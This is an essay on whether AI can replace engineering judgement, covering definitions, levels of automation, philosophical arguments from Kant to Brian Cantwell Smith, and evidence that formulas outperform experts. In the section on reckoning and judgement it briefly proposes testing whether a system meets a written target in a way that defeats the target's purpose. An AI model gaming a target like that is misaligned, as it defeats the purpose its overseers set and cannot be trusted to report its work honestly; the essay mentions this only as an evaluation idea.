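# Whether AI Can Replace Human Judgement in Engineering: Common Sense, Reasoning and the Limits of Automated Decisions

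## What judgement, common sense and automated decisions mean in engineering

Engineering judgement is the ability to use technical knowledge, experience and the particulars of a case to reach a defensible decision when rules and data do not settle the matter. Engineers use it when they choose how to model a structure, decide whether a site needs more investigation, or set aside a calculated result that looks wrong. Software has long done much of the arithmetic around such decisions. Increasingly, that software includes learned systems, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers disagree about whether these systems can take over the judgement as well.

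*What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026), published by the Institution of Civil Engineers, the British professional body, illustrates what is in dispute. It describes a geotechnical engineer, a specialist in soil and rock, who reviews an AI-generated design for a retaining wall. The calculations are correct and the design complies with the code, but she looks at the site photographs and does not like the ground. She has worked in London Clay for decades and remembers a similar site where an undocumented service trench had altered the drainage. She asks for more boreholes, which reveal that the original investigation missed a perched water table, a body of groundwater held above the general water level by a less permeable layer. Water behind a retaining wall pushes on it along with the soil, so a wall designed for drained ground may be too weak.

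Rustell, who founded and runs the AI company Inframatic, offers the story as an illustration, not as a report of an actual project. It does not show how often an engineer's unease turns out to be right, and it includes no case where an engineer spends the client's money on boreholes because of a hunch and finds nothing. Rustell also does not say whether the design software had the photographs.

### What engineers mean by judgement

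ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the United States, expects graduates to be able to use engineering judgement, yet engineers and the academics who teach them often cannot readily define it. In *Defining Engineering Judgment*, Clark, Dickerson and Toader (2025) looked for a definition at the University of Pittsburgh using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the pooled answers and then answer again. The panel consisted of 16 academics and two people from industry. Over three rounds in autumn 2024, they rated 14 descriptions of judgement from earlier literature for relevance on a scale from one to five.

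In the last round, the panellists rated decision making amid complexity and competing demands highest, with an average of 4.88. Applying one's knowledge or experience came second at 4.82, and telling important details from unimportant ones, which includes defining the right problem, came third at 4.59. Creativity came last at 3.00, and the panellists disagreed much more about it. When they wrote their own definitions, 76% mentioned decision making and only 18% mentioned tools, standards or codes.

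In the resulting working definition, an engineer applies knowledge, experience and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), takes the situation into account, and on that basis thinks critically, decides and evaluates to advance a design or solve a problem. The process also shapes the engineer for later learning. Clark and colleagues call the definition preliminary. They recruited most of the panel from people who had published on the subject, so it reflects what those who study and teach judgement agree on more than what engineers do on site. The definition also cannot settle whether a machine could exercise judgement, because it excludes machines by starting from an engineer's knowledge and experience. The rated elements are more useful for that question, because one can ask whether a learned system can do each of them.

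In *Beyond Calculations*, Gerhardt, Robinson and Faulkner (2025) draw on a study in which the researcher Gainsburg watched structural engineers at work. The engineers used judgement to decide whether a dimension had to be right to the inch or only to the foot, how far they could simplify a complicated shape, which formula suited the case, and sometimes whether to override the mathematical result. Gainsburg described their attitude to theoretical models as "skeptical reverence".

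A calculation applies a fixed procedure to its inputs, and anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same result. Engineers use judgement beforehand to choose what to calculate and how precisely, and afterwards to decide whether to believe the answer.

Reasoning is harder to separate from judgement. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. An engineer can do this without error and still be wrong if a premise is false. In the retaining wall example, the step from "the ground drains freely" to "this wall is strong enough" may have been sound, but the engineer contributed by doubting the premise. Judgement also has to end in a decision. Gerhardt and colleagues point out that critical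 thinking may stop at analysis or understanding, whereas an engineer must choose a workable option despite incomplete information and conflicting demands of cost and safety.

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that lets someone notice what matters without being told. A person with common sense knows that an emergency valve is no use behind a locked door, or that a crew in a hurry will take the easier of two routes. Rustell uses the term more broadly, to include an experienced engineer's sense of how people build things, how contractors behave and what goes wrong in practice. Much of that is professional experience that most adults lack, such as knowledge of London Clay. The distinction matters because a system trained on a great deal of text about clay could still overlook the locked door.

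Engineers also rely on conclusions they have not worked out themselves, such as manufacturers' specifications, code requirements and colleagues' advice. One engineer in Gainsburg's study came to trust a vendor's figures because earlier dealings had shown how well the vendor understood wood. Delegation means handing all or part of a decision to a machine. Engineers who delegate therefore already have habits for deciding whose word to accept.

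### How a rule-based program, a simulation and a learned system reach an output

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much pressure a foundation can put on the ground before the soil gives way. A rule-based program, a numerical simulation and a learned system can each estimate this, by quite different methods.

A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote in advance. For a long footing on the surface of dry sand, the textbook formula for the pressure at failure is

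q = ½ × γ × B × Nγ

where γ is the weight of a cubic metre of soil, B is the width of the footing and Nγ is a factor that grows with the sand's angle of friction. Take soil at 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, a footing 2 metres wide and a friction angle of 30 degrees. The factor published by the geotechnical engineer G. G. Meyerhof is then about 15.7, and the pressure at failure about 280 kilopascals. The program compares this with the pressure from the building, allows a safety margin and reports a pass or a fail. The same inputs always give the same output, and an engineer can check every line. The weakness lies in cases that the programmer did not foresee. In the 1980s developers tried to capture the knowledge of specialists in large sets of rules, known as expert systems. According to Bekele (2026), in *GeoMCP*, these often failed on cases outside their scope and took a lot of work to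 update as design codes changed.

A numerical simulation starts from physics. The software divides the footing and the ground into thousands of small pieces, applies equations of force and deformation to each piece, and solves them together as the load increases, until the soil in the model yields. People write the equations, but the software calculates the result, and the way the ground fails can surprise the engineer who built the model. The result still depends on that engineer's description of the site, so it will not account for a perched water table that nobody included in the model.

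Developers train a learned system on examples instead of writing a formula for the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning uses a network of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, and over many repetitions the errors shrink. For the footing, developers could train a network on records of foundations that had failed under known loads. It would return a pressure for a new footing, which might well be accurate if the new case resembled the records. But, as Bekele notes, such a network does not show why it gives that value or how a change in the design would alter it. It may also do badly after a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used.

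Language models are also learned systems, first trained on vast amounts of text and then refined, in part by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Many now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these reasoning systems. A language model can produce both the formula and the calculation for the footing, which makes its errors hard to spot. Bekele gives the example of a model that is asked to use Meyerhof's method but uses a different expression for the factor, Nγ = 2(Nq + 1) tan φ′, where φ′ is the friction angle and Nq is a related factor. For the footing above, this gives about 22.4, where Meyerhof's expression gives 15.7. The calculated pressure at failure is then near 400 kilopascals, more than 40% higher than with Meyerhof's expression, and no error message appears. Bekele presents this mix-up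 as a possibility, not a test result, and a tired engineer with a textbook could make it too.

In practice, developers combine these methods. Bekele's system, GeoMCP, stores formulas in readable data files with their sources and limits. The language model picks the method and supplies the inputs, and a conventional engine does the arithmetic. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a similar system, in which a language model generates code for a structural calculation and the agent runs it. These arrangements make the arithmetic dependable but leave the language model to choose the method and inputs, a choice for which Gainsburg's engineers used their judgement.

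Whether a system legally counts as AI in the EU does not depend only on whether it learns from data. The European Commission counts expert systems as AI under the EU's AI Act, although they learn nothing from data. It excludes programs that only carry out fixed human instructions, as well as some learned components that speed up an established physical simulation, for example by approximating turbulence in a weather model.

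### Automated decisions in design, checking, inspection and control

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. This definition includes many functions that are not decisions. The European Commission describes a recommendation as a suggestion that people will evaluate, which becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically. An automated decision is therefore a choice that takes effect without a person making it in the particular case, although people will have made general choices beforehand, such as which limits to set.

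In design, software proposes what to build. *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (2025) surveyed language models in work on soil and foundations and found them being used to extract data, assist with design calculations and numerical modelling, and support risk assessment. Adoption was early when the survey appeared in July 2025, and the models have improved a good deal since.

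Checking means determining whether a proposed design meets requirements. Singapore's online platform for building approvals, CORENET X, includes a tool that compares digital building models with government agencies' rules. CORENET X's *Model Checker* lists insufficient headroom and undersized bicycle parking among the common faults. When the tool flags an issue, a "qualified person", the professional responsible for the submission, has to review it and confirm that the design complies. The tool's first version covers only selected clauses of the agencies' codes. From 1 October 2026, all new projects of 5,000 square metres or more must go through the platform, according to the Building and Construction Authority's *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures*.

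An inspection helps engineers decide whether an existing bridge or pump needs repair, restrictions on its use or nothing at all. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, suggests that these models can turn raw sensor data and technicians' logs into structured findings. Someone still has to use those findings to decide, for example, whether to close a bridge.

Real-time control is different because the output acts on equipment at once. ITWeb reports that in Google's data centres, a controller takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors every five minutes and feeds it to neural networks, which predict how different combinations of actions will affect energy use. The system picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints and sends them back to the data centre, where local controls verify them. Reviewers may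 have months to find a fault in a foundation design before anyone pours concrete, but they would have minutes at most to catch a faulty cooling command.

### Levels of automation

A task can be partly automated in many ways. The usual vocabulary for describing them comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Their model separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

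They used a ten-point scale for decisions and actions. At level 1, the person does everything without help from the computer. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

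Singapore's Model Checker belongs near the bottom of this scale because it automates much of the analysis but leaves the professional to decide what to change. Google's cooling system has occupied two positions. The first version, from 2016, made recommendations, and data centre managers decided whether to implement them, which is roughly level 4. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the resulting savings at around 40% of the energy used for cooling. In 2018 Google let the system act directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the new arrangement as direct control under the supervision of the centres' operators, which places it at about level 7. The task stayed the same, but the operators now supervised decisions they had previously made themselves.

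In a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such scales predict much and question whether they help with the design and operation of highly automated systems. The levels are safest as a way to describe how work is divided between people and machines, because an engineer cannot judge from a system's level whether that division is a good one.

People disagree about how far engineering decisions should be automated. Some hold that judgement is more than calculation and that a machine that only processes information cannot supply it. The philosopher Michael Davis similarly compares someone who has an engineer's knowledge without the judgement to a reference book. Others argue that engineers are justified in delegating decisions to formulas and automatic systems where these have matched or beaten experts. A third view, which would apply however much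 the machines improved, is that people must keep the power to decide and must answer for the result. The American rule of responsible charge, for example, requires a licensed engineer to actively direct and control the work from start to finish.

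## The case that judgement is more than calculation

Long before computers existed, philosophers argued that judgement cannot consist only of following rules. In the twentieth century, others added arguments about how people notice what is relevant, knowledge they cannot put into words, and whether a machine can care if it is right. These arguments differ in which machines they exclude. Most count heavily against programs whose rules a person wrote in advance, and much less against systems that learn from data.

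### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether or not a case falls under a given rule. The argument, with one unstated step filled in, runs as follows:

1. To apply a rule, someone has to decide whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. If a second rule governs that decision, someone has to decide how the second rule applies, and the same goes for a third.
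3. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules.
4. So at some point people must apply a rule without a further rule to guide them.

Suppose a design code gives one set of strengths for clay that has time to drain as it is loaded, and another for clay that does not. The engineer has to decide which kind of clay is on the site. A supplementary rule might set a threshold for permeability, the ease with which water passes through soil. She then has to decide whether three borehole samples represent the ground behind the wall when one contained a seam of sand. A rule about sampling might help, but she would have to interpret that too.

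Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from instruction. A physician or a judge may know enough rules to teach the subject well and still misapply them, because they lack either natural talent or practice on real cases.

Michael Davis applies a similar argument to engineers in *A Plea for Judgment* (2012). He contrasts judgement with following a procedure such as arithmetic, since two structural engineers can prefer different designs for a skyscraper without either being mistaken. Good judgement also takes account of things that nobody could have listed beforehand. People therefore decide how far to trust an engineer's opinion of a bridge partly by asking whether she has walked across it and crawled among its girders, which a database has not done. Davis concludes that there can be no computer program for judgement as long as programs consist entirely of algorithms.

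But Davis accepts that a program can sometimes substitute for judgement. Chess programs, for example, generally beat people by calculating far more moves than a person could, rather than by having a feel for the board. This concession weakens the case considerably, since a client who wants a safe wall may be content with a good substitute. Davis's conclusion also depends on how judgement is defined. If the definition excludes following a procedure, no procedure can count as judgement, however good its results. Davis admits to having no theory of how judgement works and asks for one. Francis et al. report that little research on engineering judgement appeared in the following decade.

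Kant's regress is harder to dismiss, but it does not rule out machines. The series of rules ends in a computer too, because the processor's circuits make it carry out an instruction without another rule for how to do so. The regress does establish that no set of written rules, however large, can guarantee that it will be applied correctly. A program that calculates the pressure a footing can bear will multiply whatever numbers it receives. Whoever typed in a friction angle of 30 degrees had already decided that the ground was sand and that the test results were good enough to use.

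The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) rejected a related argument, that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver who has learned to stop at red and go at green, for example, has no rule for when a fault lights both. But Turing replied that the argument confuses rules of conduct, which a person can be aware of and act on, with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. An engineer may have no rule for when to distrust a site, yet the brain processes behind her distrust may all follow laws of nature.

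It is also impossible to show that such laws do not exist, because nobody could ever say that they had searched enough. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. The program followed fixed rules, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough about them from its answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

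Turing's reply shows that a machine might be able to judge even if no one can write a rulebook for judgement. It does not show that anyone can build a machine that judges as well as an engineer, because the laws behind judgement might exist but be far too complicated to write down. Developers can get round this difficulty by training a machine on examples of good decisions, which does not require knowing those laws. Kant also thought that examples sharpen judgement, and called them its go-cart, meaning the wheeled frame that helped small children learn to walk. But he distrusted them too, because examples seldom fit a rule exactly and people who rely on them can lose sight of the general principle. An engineer might have a similar worry about a network that closely fits its records of failed foundations and is then used on a different soil.

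### Relevance and the frame problem

In Rustell's story of the retaining wall, the engineer had to notice that drainage was an issue before she could apply any rule about it. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a version of this difficulty in 1969, when they were using formal logic to describe how actions change the world. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, illustrates their method with a lamp. One statement records that pressing the switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and another that selling the lamp changes who owns it. A program must also be able to conclude that pressing the switch doesn't change the owner. If programmers have to write out every such non-effect, a world with 50 possible actions and 200 facts may need as many as 10,000 statements (50 × 200), nearly all of them trivial. This became known as the frame problem.

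Logicians found ways round the frame problem, for instance by assuming that every fact persists unless an action affects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version as more or less solved. Philosophers had meanwhile taken up the wider question of how anyone with many beliefs works out which of them to reconsider when something changes, without going through them all.

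Daniel Dennett posed the question through a story about robots. A robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, with the bomb on it. The designers then build a second robot that deduces the consequences of each action before it moves. It has just proved that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting another proof, when the bomb goes off. They program a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it is still marking thousands of them as irrelevant, one by one, when the bomb goes off.

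The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote the phrase in their reply, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. They accept that a mind cannot know what will be relevant before thinking about it, and look for an account of how it could still have reasonable expectations. Reasonable expectations are a fairer standard for engineering than advance knowledge, since the engineer who asked for more boreholes did not know that they would reveal water.

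The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based an argument against the AI of his time on relevance, first in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His first premise is that whether a fact is relevant depends on the task. An old service trench, for example, matters to a wall's drainage but not to its colour. A machine that stores its knowledge as a list of facts therefore needs a way to pick out the ones that matter. If it uses further facts to do so, it must pick out the relevant ones among those too, which is the regress of rules in another form. Skilled people, however, usually see what matters without searching this way. Dreyfus concluded that their skill is not a fast search through a list, and that a machine that can only search a list cannot have it.

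Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described five stages through which people progress from novice to expert. Novices follow rules regardless of context, as when a learner driver changes gear at a set speed. Competent performers choose a plan and work out what matters to it. Experts have seen so many cases that they immediately recognise what a new one requires. On this account, a graduate engineer goes through a checklist for a site investigation, whereas her senior colleague looks at a photograph and sees a drainage problem. Hubert Dreyfus thought that people could see situations this way only because they had bodies, needs and a place in a shared way of life.

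The description fits much professional experience, but it is a weaker account of how experts think. People who say they did not search know only that they were not aware of searching, and Turing's distinction between conscious rules and underlying laws applies here too. Experts' immediate perceptions can also be mistaken.

A neural network does not search a list of facts either. Training determines which features of the input most affect its output, so nobody has to specify them in advance. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that AI systems could learn what is relevant in this general way, from feedback and experience in an environment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus recognised in 1988 that networks avoided the objection to lists, but they suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it were a good deal like a person. Any two building sites resemble each other in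 countless respects, and a network may group them by one that no engineer would think important, such as the light in the photographs.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a related "prediction frame problem", in which a model is limited to its training data and cannot keep learning as new symbols come into use. This claim is too strong for language models that can read a new specification and apply its terms, though reading it does not change their weights. Other work has turned the older puzzles into tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recasts the frame problem as a written prompt, and in the experiments for *ProRAC* (2025), language models sometimes failed to update the state of objects after an action. Experiments like these are needed to find out how well a particular system picks out what matters, because Dreyfus's argument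 about lists cannot settle that in advance.

### Knowledge that engineers cannot state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the name tacit knowledge to what people know but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), includes the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the curve produces the sideways push that rights the bicycle. In a simplified form, the curve that balances a lean of angle θ has a radius r given by

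r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. At twice the speed it is four times as large, about 58 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this, and someone who learned the formula would still fall off.

The argument against machines has two premises: skilled people rely on knowledge they cannot fully state, and programmers can write into a program only what somebody can state. If both are true, a program written this way lacks part of what skilled people know.

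The sociologist Harry Collins found an example of this in British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser first developed in Canada, in the early 1970s. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had dealt personally with people who had already built a working laser, and even that was not always enough. Part of the reason, discovered later, was that one of the electrical leads had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser had kept the lead short without knowing that it mattered.

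Once someone had identified the lead, they could pass the knowledge on in a single sentence. Some tacit knowledge is therefore just knowledge that nobody has stated yet. Other tacit knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle, seems different, because stating the rule does not transfer the skill. The laser builders' difficulty does not show which kind most engineering judgement is.

The second premise fails for learned systems, because their developers supply examples and do not have to state the rule. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, points out that people throwing a snowball also predict where it will land using an implicit model learned from experience. Instagram's nudity filter works similarly. Nobody could define unacceptable nudity precisely enough for a rule-based program, so people labelled a very large set of pictures as acceptable or unacceptable,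 and the network learned the pattern from the labelled pictures.

Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. A senior engineer's colleagues are often in the same position. She may have only a gut feeling that a seal will not hold, but they are right to take it seriously if she has usually been right about seals. By the same reasoning, a machine's inability to explain itself is not enough on its own to disqualify it. Bolander makes a similar point about a Danish system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Nobody would expect a person to explain exactly which sounds had made them suspicious. With the system's warnings, staff detected more cases, though they also sent out a few more ambulances.

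Implicit knowledge is hard to correct, though. Instagram's nudity filter once blocked a picture of an Easter cake. Bolander explains that the developers had no simple way to add the fact that such cakes are not naked people to the network. They could only train it on more labelled pictures, without knowing whether that would fix the error. When an engineer makes a mistake about a seal, a colleague can explain why she was wrong, and she can apply the correction the next day to a seal of a different design.

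A learned system can pick up an unstated pattern only if the pattern has left traces in its training data. A system trained on the published papers about the TEA laser would have done no better than the laboratories that failed, since the papers did not mention the lead. One trained on the layouts of working and faulty lasers might have found the pattern. Construction firms keep drawings and calculations, but they may have no record of why someone asked for another borehole, or of a result that an engineer considered and rejected.

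The regress of rules, Dreyfus's point about relevance and Polanyi's about tacit knowledge are thus strongest against programs that people write rule by rule. For systems that learn from examples, they support the narrower claim that the examples must contain what an experienced engineer has learned from, and that the system must generalise from them in ways that suit the next site.

### Practical wisdom and the judging of particulars

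Writers on engineering judgement often compare it with Aristotle's *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. He meant the ability to respond reliably to a situation with an action that makes life better. This requires both general knowledge and the knowledge of particulars that comes with experience. Aristotle noticed that young people can be excellent at geometry and still lack practical wisdom. Davis gives the example of medical students who dissect a body and find that its organs are not quite where the textbook shows them. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Intellectual Virtue of Engineering* closely relates *phronesis* to the judgement that engineers constantly take for granted but rarely try to explain.

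Davis thinks judgement is different from practical wisdom. Practical wisdom covers the whole of life, whereas an engineer can have excellent judgement about seals and very poor judgement about her own family. This distinction makes judgement easier to automate, because a system would not need to be wise about everything to judge one class of foundations well.

Pettersen (2026), writing on a personal blog, claims that practical wisdom cannot be reduced to a general rule or a statistical model, because it must distinguish situations that look similar but need different responses. The claim is made without support, and developers already train classifiers to separate cases that look alike. One can measure how well a classifier does this for a given kind of ground. Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom also includes aiming at the right thing, which is harder to measure. An engineer asked for a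 taller retaining wall, for example, may advise the client not to cut into the slope at all. A program that minimises the concrete in the wall cannot give this advice, because its developers have fixed the aim. A language model might give it, because similar advice appeared in its training text. Pettersen suggests that Aristotle would have asked whether the advice helped a human being to act well, and advice from a machine could pass that test.

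The German-American political thinker Hannah Arendt developed the idea of judging particulars further. *Engineering Judgment and Education* (2024) uses her work to criticise a common view in engineering schools, that good judgement is what remains once people remove their biases. The paper's main example is Carter Racing, a classroom exercise introduced by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin in 1987, in which students decide whether a team should start in a car race. Most classes vote to race, and the teacher then reveals that they have repeated the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The usual lesson is about overconfidence, group pressure and reliance on incomplete information. Occasionally, though, a student objects that sending astronauts into space is not the same as starting a car race, and the paper defends this objection.

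Kant distinguished judgements that apply an existing rule to a case from judgements about cases for which no rule is available. Arendt started from this distinction and held that all social and political judgements are of the second kind. People who judge in this way consider how the matter looks to others, whose agreement they will eventually need, rather than deducing the answer from a principle. *Engineering Judgment and Education* contrasts this with a formal definition by Hector Giuliano and colleagues, in which an agent uses judgement when it picks one of several standards of rationality by critical thinking, then chooses from a set of possible actions one that is satisfactory by that standard. This wording does not obviously exclude a machine, at least if a machine can think critically. However, the definition takes the set of possible actions as given, and deciding what the options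 are is often most of an engineer's work.

Critics of Arendt doubt that her account of judgement leaves room for standards. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that it cannot explain how people reach legitimate agreement through reasoned argument. Ronald Beiner objected that, on her view, nobody could call a judgement uninformed. That would be a serious loss in engineering, where an engineer checking a colleague's work has to be able to say that the colleague ignored the groundwater data.

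Separating estimates from decisions makes the dispute easier to settle. An estimate is biased if it tends to miss the correct value in one direction, so bias requires a correct value. The chance that a seal will fail at a given temperature has one, at least in principle, and removing bias brings the estimate closer to it. But no measurement could show whether it is right to launch with that chance of failure and seven people aboard. Arendt's view is therefore plausible for the decision but misleading for the estimate. If a formula predicts failures better than engineers do, that is a good reason to use it for the estimate, but someone must still decide how much risk the crew should run.

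### Reckoning, judgement and stakes

The late philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith meant his argument to apply to learned systems as much as to hand-written programs. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk based on his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the calculation at which computers excel "reckoning". Judgement, for Smith, is deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. The main argument can be set out in five steps:

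1. A system reckons if people can interpret what it does as being about the world, although the system does not understand what its representations are about.
2. To judge, a system must distinguish a thing from a description of the thing, give way to the thing when the two disagree, and care about the difference.
3. A system can care only if something is at stake for it.
4. Nothing is at stake for any existing AI system, or for any that researchers have proposed.
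5. So these systems reckon and do not judge.

In a review of the book, Krishnan (2020) places it in a tradition that includes Dreyfus and the philosopher John Haugeland, who both drew on Martin Heidegger. Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Topos Institute, 2025).

Smith explains the second step with a USB stick. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand, so the file goes to the wrong one. Smith argues that the computer could not even represent the mistake, because it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick the user meant.

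Something similar could happen on a bridge. Suppose a technician accidentally swaps two cables, so that the channel labelled "north bearing" now carries readings from the south bearing. The monitoring software goes on reporting that the north bearing is sound. Checking the sensors' serial numbers would catch this swap, and developers can add a check for any other mix-up they think of. A swap can fool people too, but on Smith's account they would respond differently from the software to later evidence. When an inspector reports rust and movement at the north bearing, an engineer who cares about the bearing will doubt the reading and go to look.

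Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, finds it hard to tell where Smith is describing a definite mechanism and where he is only using a placeholder for a future theory. Smith also describes judgement as "something like phronesis", involving wisdom, prudence and even virtue. That is a much higher standard than reaching a defensible decision when rules and data don't settle the question. A system might fall short of it and still exercise judgement in the sense engineers usually mean.

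In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell (2026), an AI researcher who knew Smith for thirty years, believes that the argument still holds. She classes AI's gold medals in mathematics competitions and its fluent conversation as achievements of reckoning. In her view, language models have no self for which anything could be at stake. They also start from human text, in which people have already divided the world into objects and properties, so the models never had to do so themselves. She argues that however much data developers use, there will be an "everything else" that AI cannot yet deal with reliably.

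Engineers could test this last claim. If Smith and Mitchell are right, systems with nothing at stake should do markedly worse than engineers when the records differ from the world in ways that nobody anticipated. An examiner could give a system the drawings for a wall and a photograph of the finished wall with a drain missing, ask only about the concrete, and see whether it mentions the drain. Other tests could show whether it asks for more evidence unprompted, withholds an answer when the evidence is poor, or meets a written target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. If such systems did as well as good engineers across a wide range of these cases, that would be evidence against the view that this kind of judgement requires a stake. A defender could reply that the systems were still only reckoning, but the distinction between reckoning and judgement would then no longer predict what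 they do.

Engineers already trust many devices that have no stake in the outcome. They trust a relief valve to open at a set pressure because they know the conditions in which it works and because someone tests it. Nobody can write a complete list of those conditions for a learned system that has to assess unfamiliar ground. An engineer's stake has some value there. She may lose her licence or have to face the people who live below the wall, so she has a reason to look again at something nobody asked her about.

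An engineer whose licence is at risk has a reason to check a design carefully, but she may also have a stake in finishing on time and keeping the client, which can make her look less carefully. A stake is therefore at best a reason to expect careful checking. If a system proved to check as well as she does in the conditions where engineers meant to use it, its lack of a stake would be no reason to reject its technical findings. Some people, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, have still held that there are decisions people should not hand over even to a capable machine. The machine also doesn't need a stake of its own for someone to have a reason to check its work. An engineer who signs for a design that software proposed still risks her licence, so she has a reason to check it, provided that she has the time and knowledge to do so.

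## The case for automation from its record

People who favour delegating decisions to machines usually ask whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes, rather than whether machines can really judge. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Engineers have also built devices that shut down reactors and disconnect power lines without human approval. These records justify delegating many decisions. But most of the evidence concerns narrow tasks that recur often, and it comes more from fixed formulas and hand-written rules than from learned systems.

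### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining evidence to make predictions. In mechanical prediction, a fixed formula or algorithm combines the evidence, while in what Meehl called clinical prediction, an expert combines it in their head. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl restricted the contest to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The expert and the formula had to work from the same information, and Meehl scored both on how often they were right over many cases. An expert could still help to produce the information, for example by recording how a patient behaved, because Meehl was comparing only how it was combined.

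About 20 studies comparing formulas with experts were available in 1954, and in all of them the formula did at least as well. In one of the earliest, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men who came before the Illinois parole board, such as whether they had held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would break parole, one was right 30% of the time and the other 51%. The points system was also right 51% of the time, and it produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

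In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They found 136 comparisons in psychology and medicine, ranging from IQ to heart disease. In each, experts and a formula assessed the same cases, and the experts had at least as much information. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons and the experts in about 6%, and the other 48% were close enough to count as ties. By Recht's account, a later meta-analysis of 48 predictions by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues gave a similar result, with the formula doing better in 52%, the experts in 10% and neither in 38%.

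A study of purchasing comes closer to engineers' work than these comparisons, none of which involved a structure or a machine. *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account of research by the sociologist Chris Snijders, who built a model from the records of 5,200 computer equipment purchases by Dutch companies. The model predicted whether a purchase would stay within budget, arrive on time and satisfy the buyer. On new purchases, it did better than purchasing managers, including above-average ones, and veteran managers did no better than beginners.

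Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, turn such results into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, a formula's predictions are at least as reliable as an expert's, and typically more reliable. They limit the rule to social prediction, which mostly concerns what people will do or how they will fare. The 10% advantage may not carry over to engineering, because an engineer predicting how far a building will settle can draw on physical theory, which a parole board cannot. But engineers apply that theory largely through formulas, so they already accept much of Meehl's conclusion.

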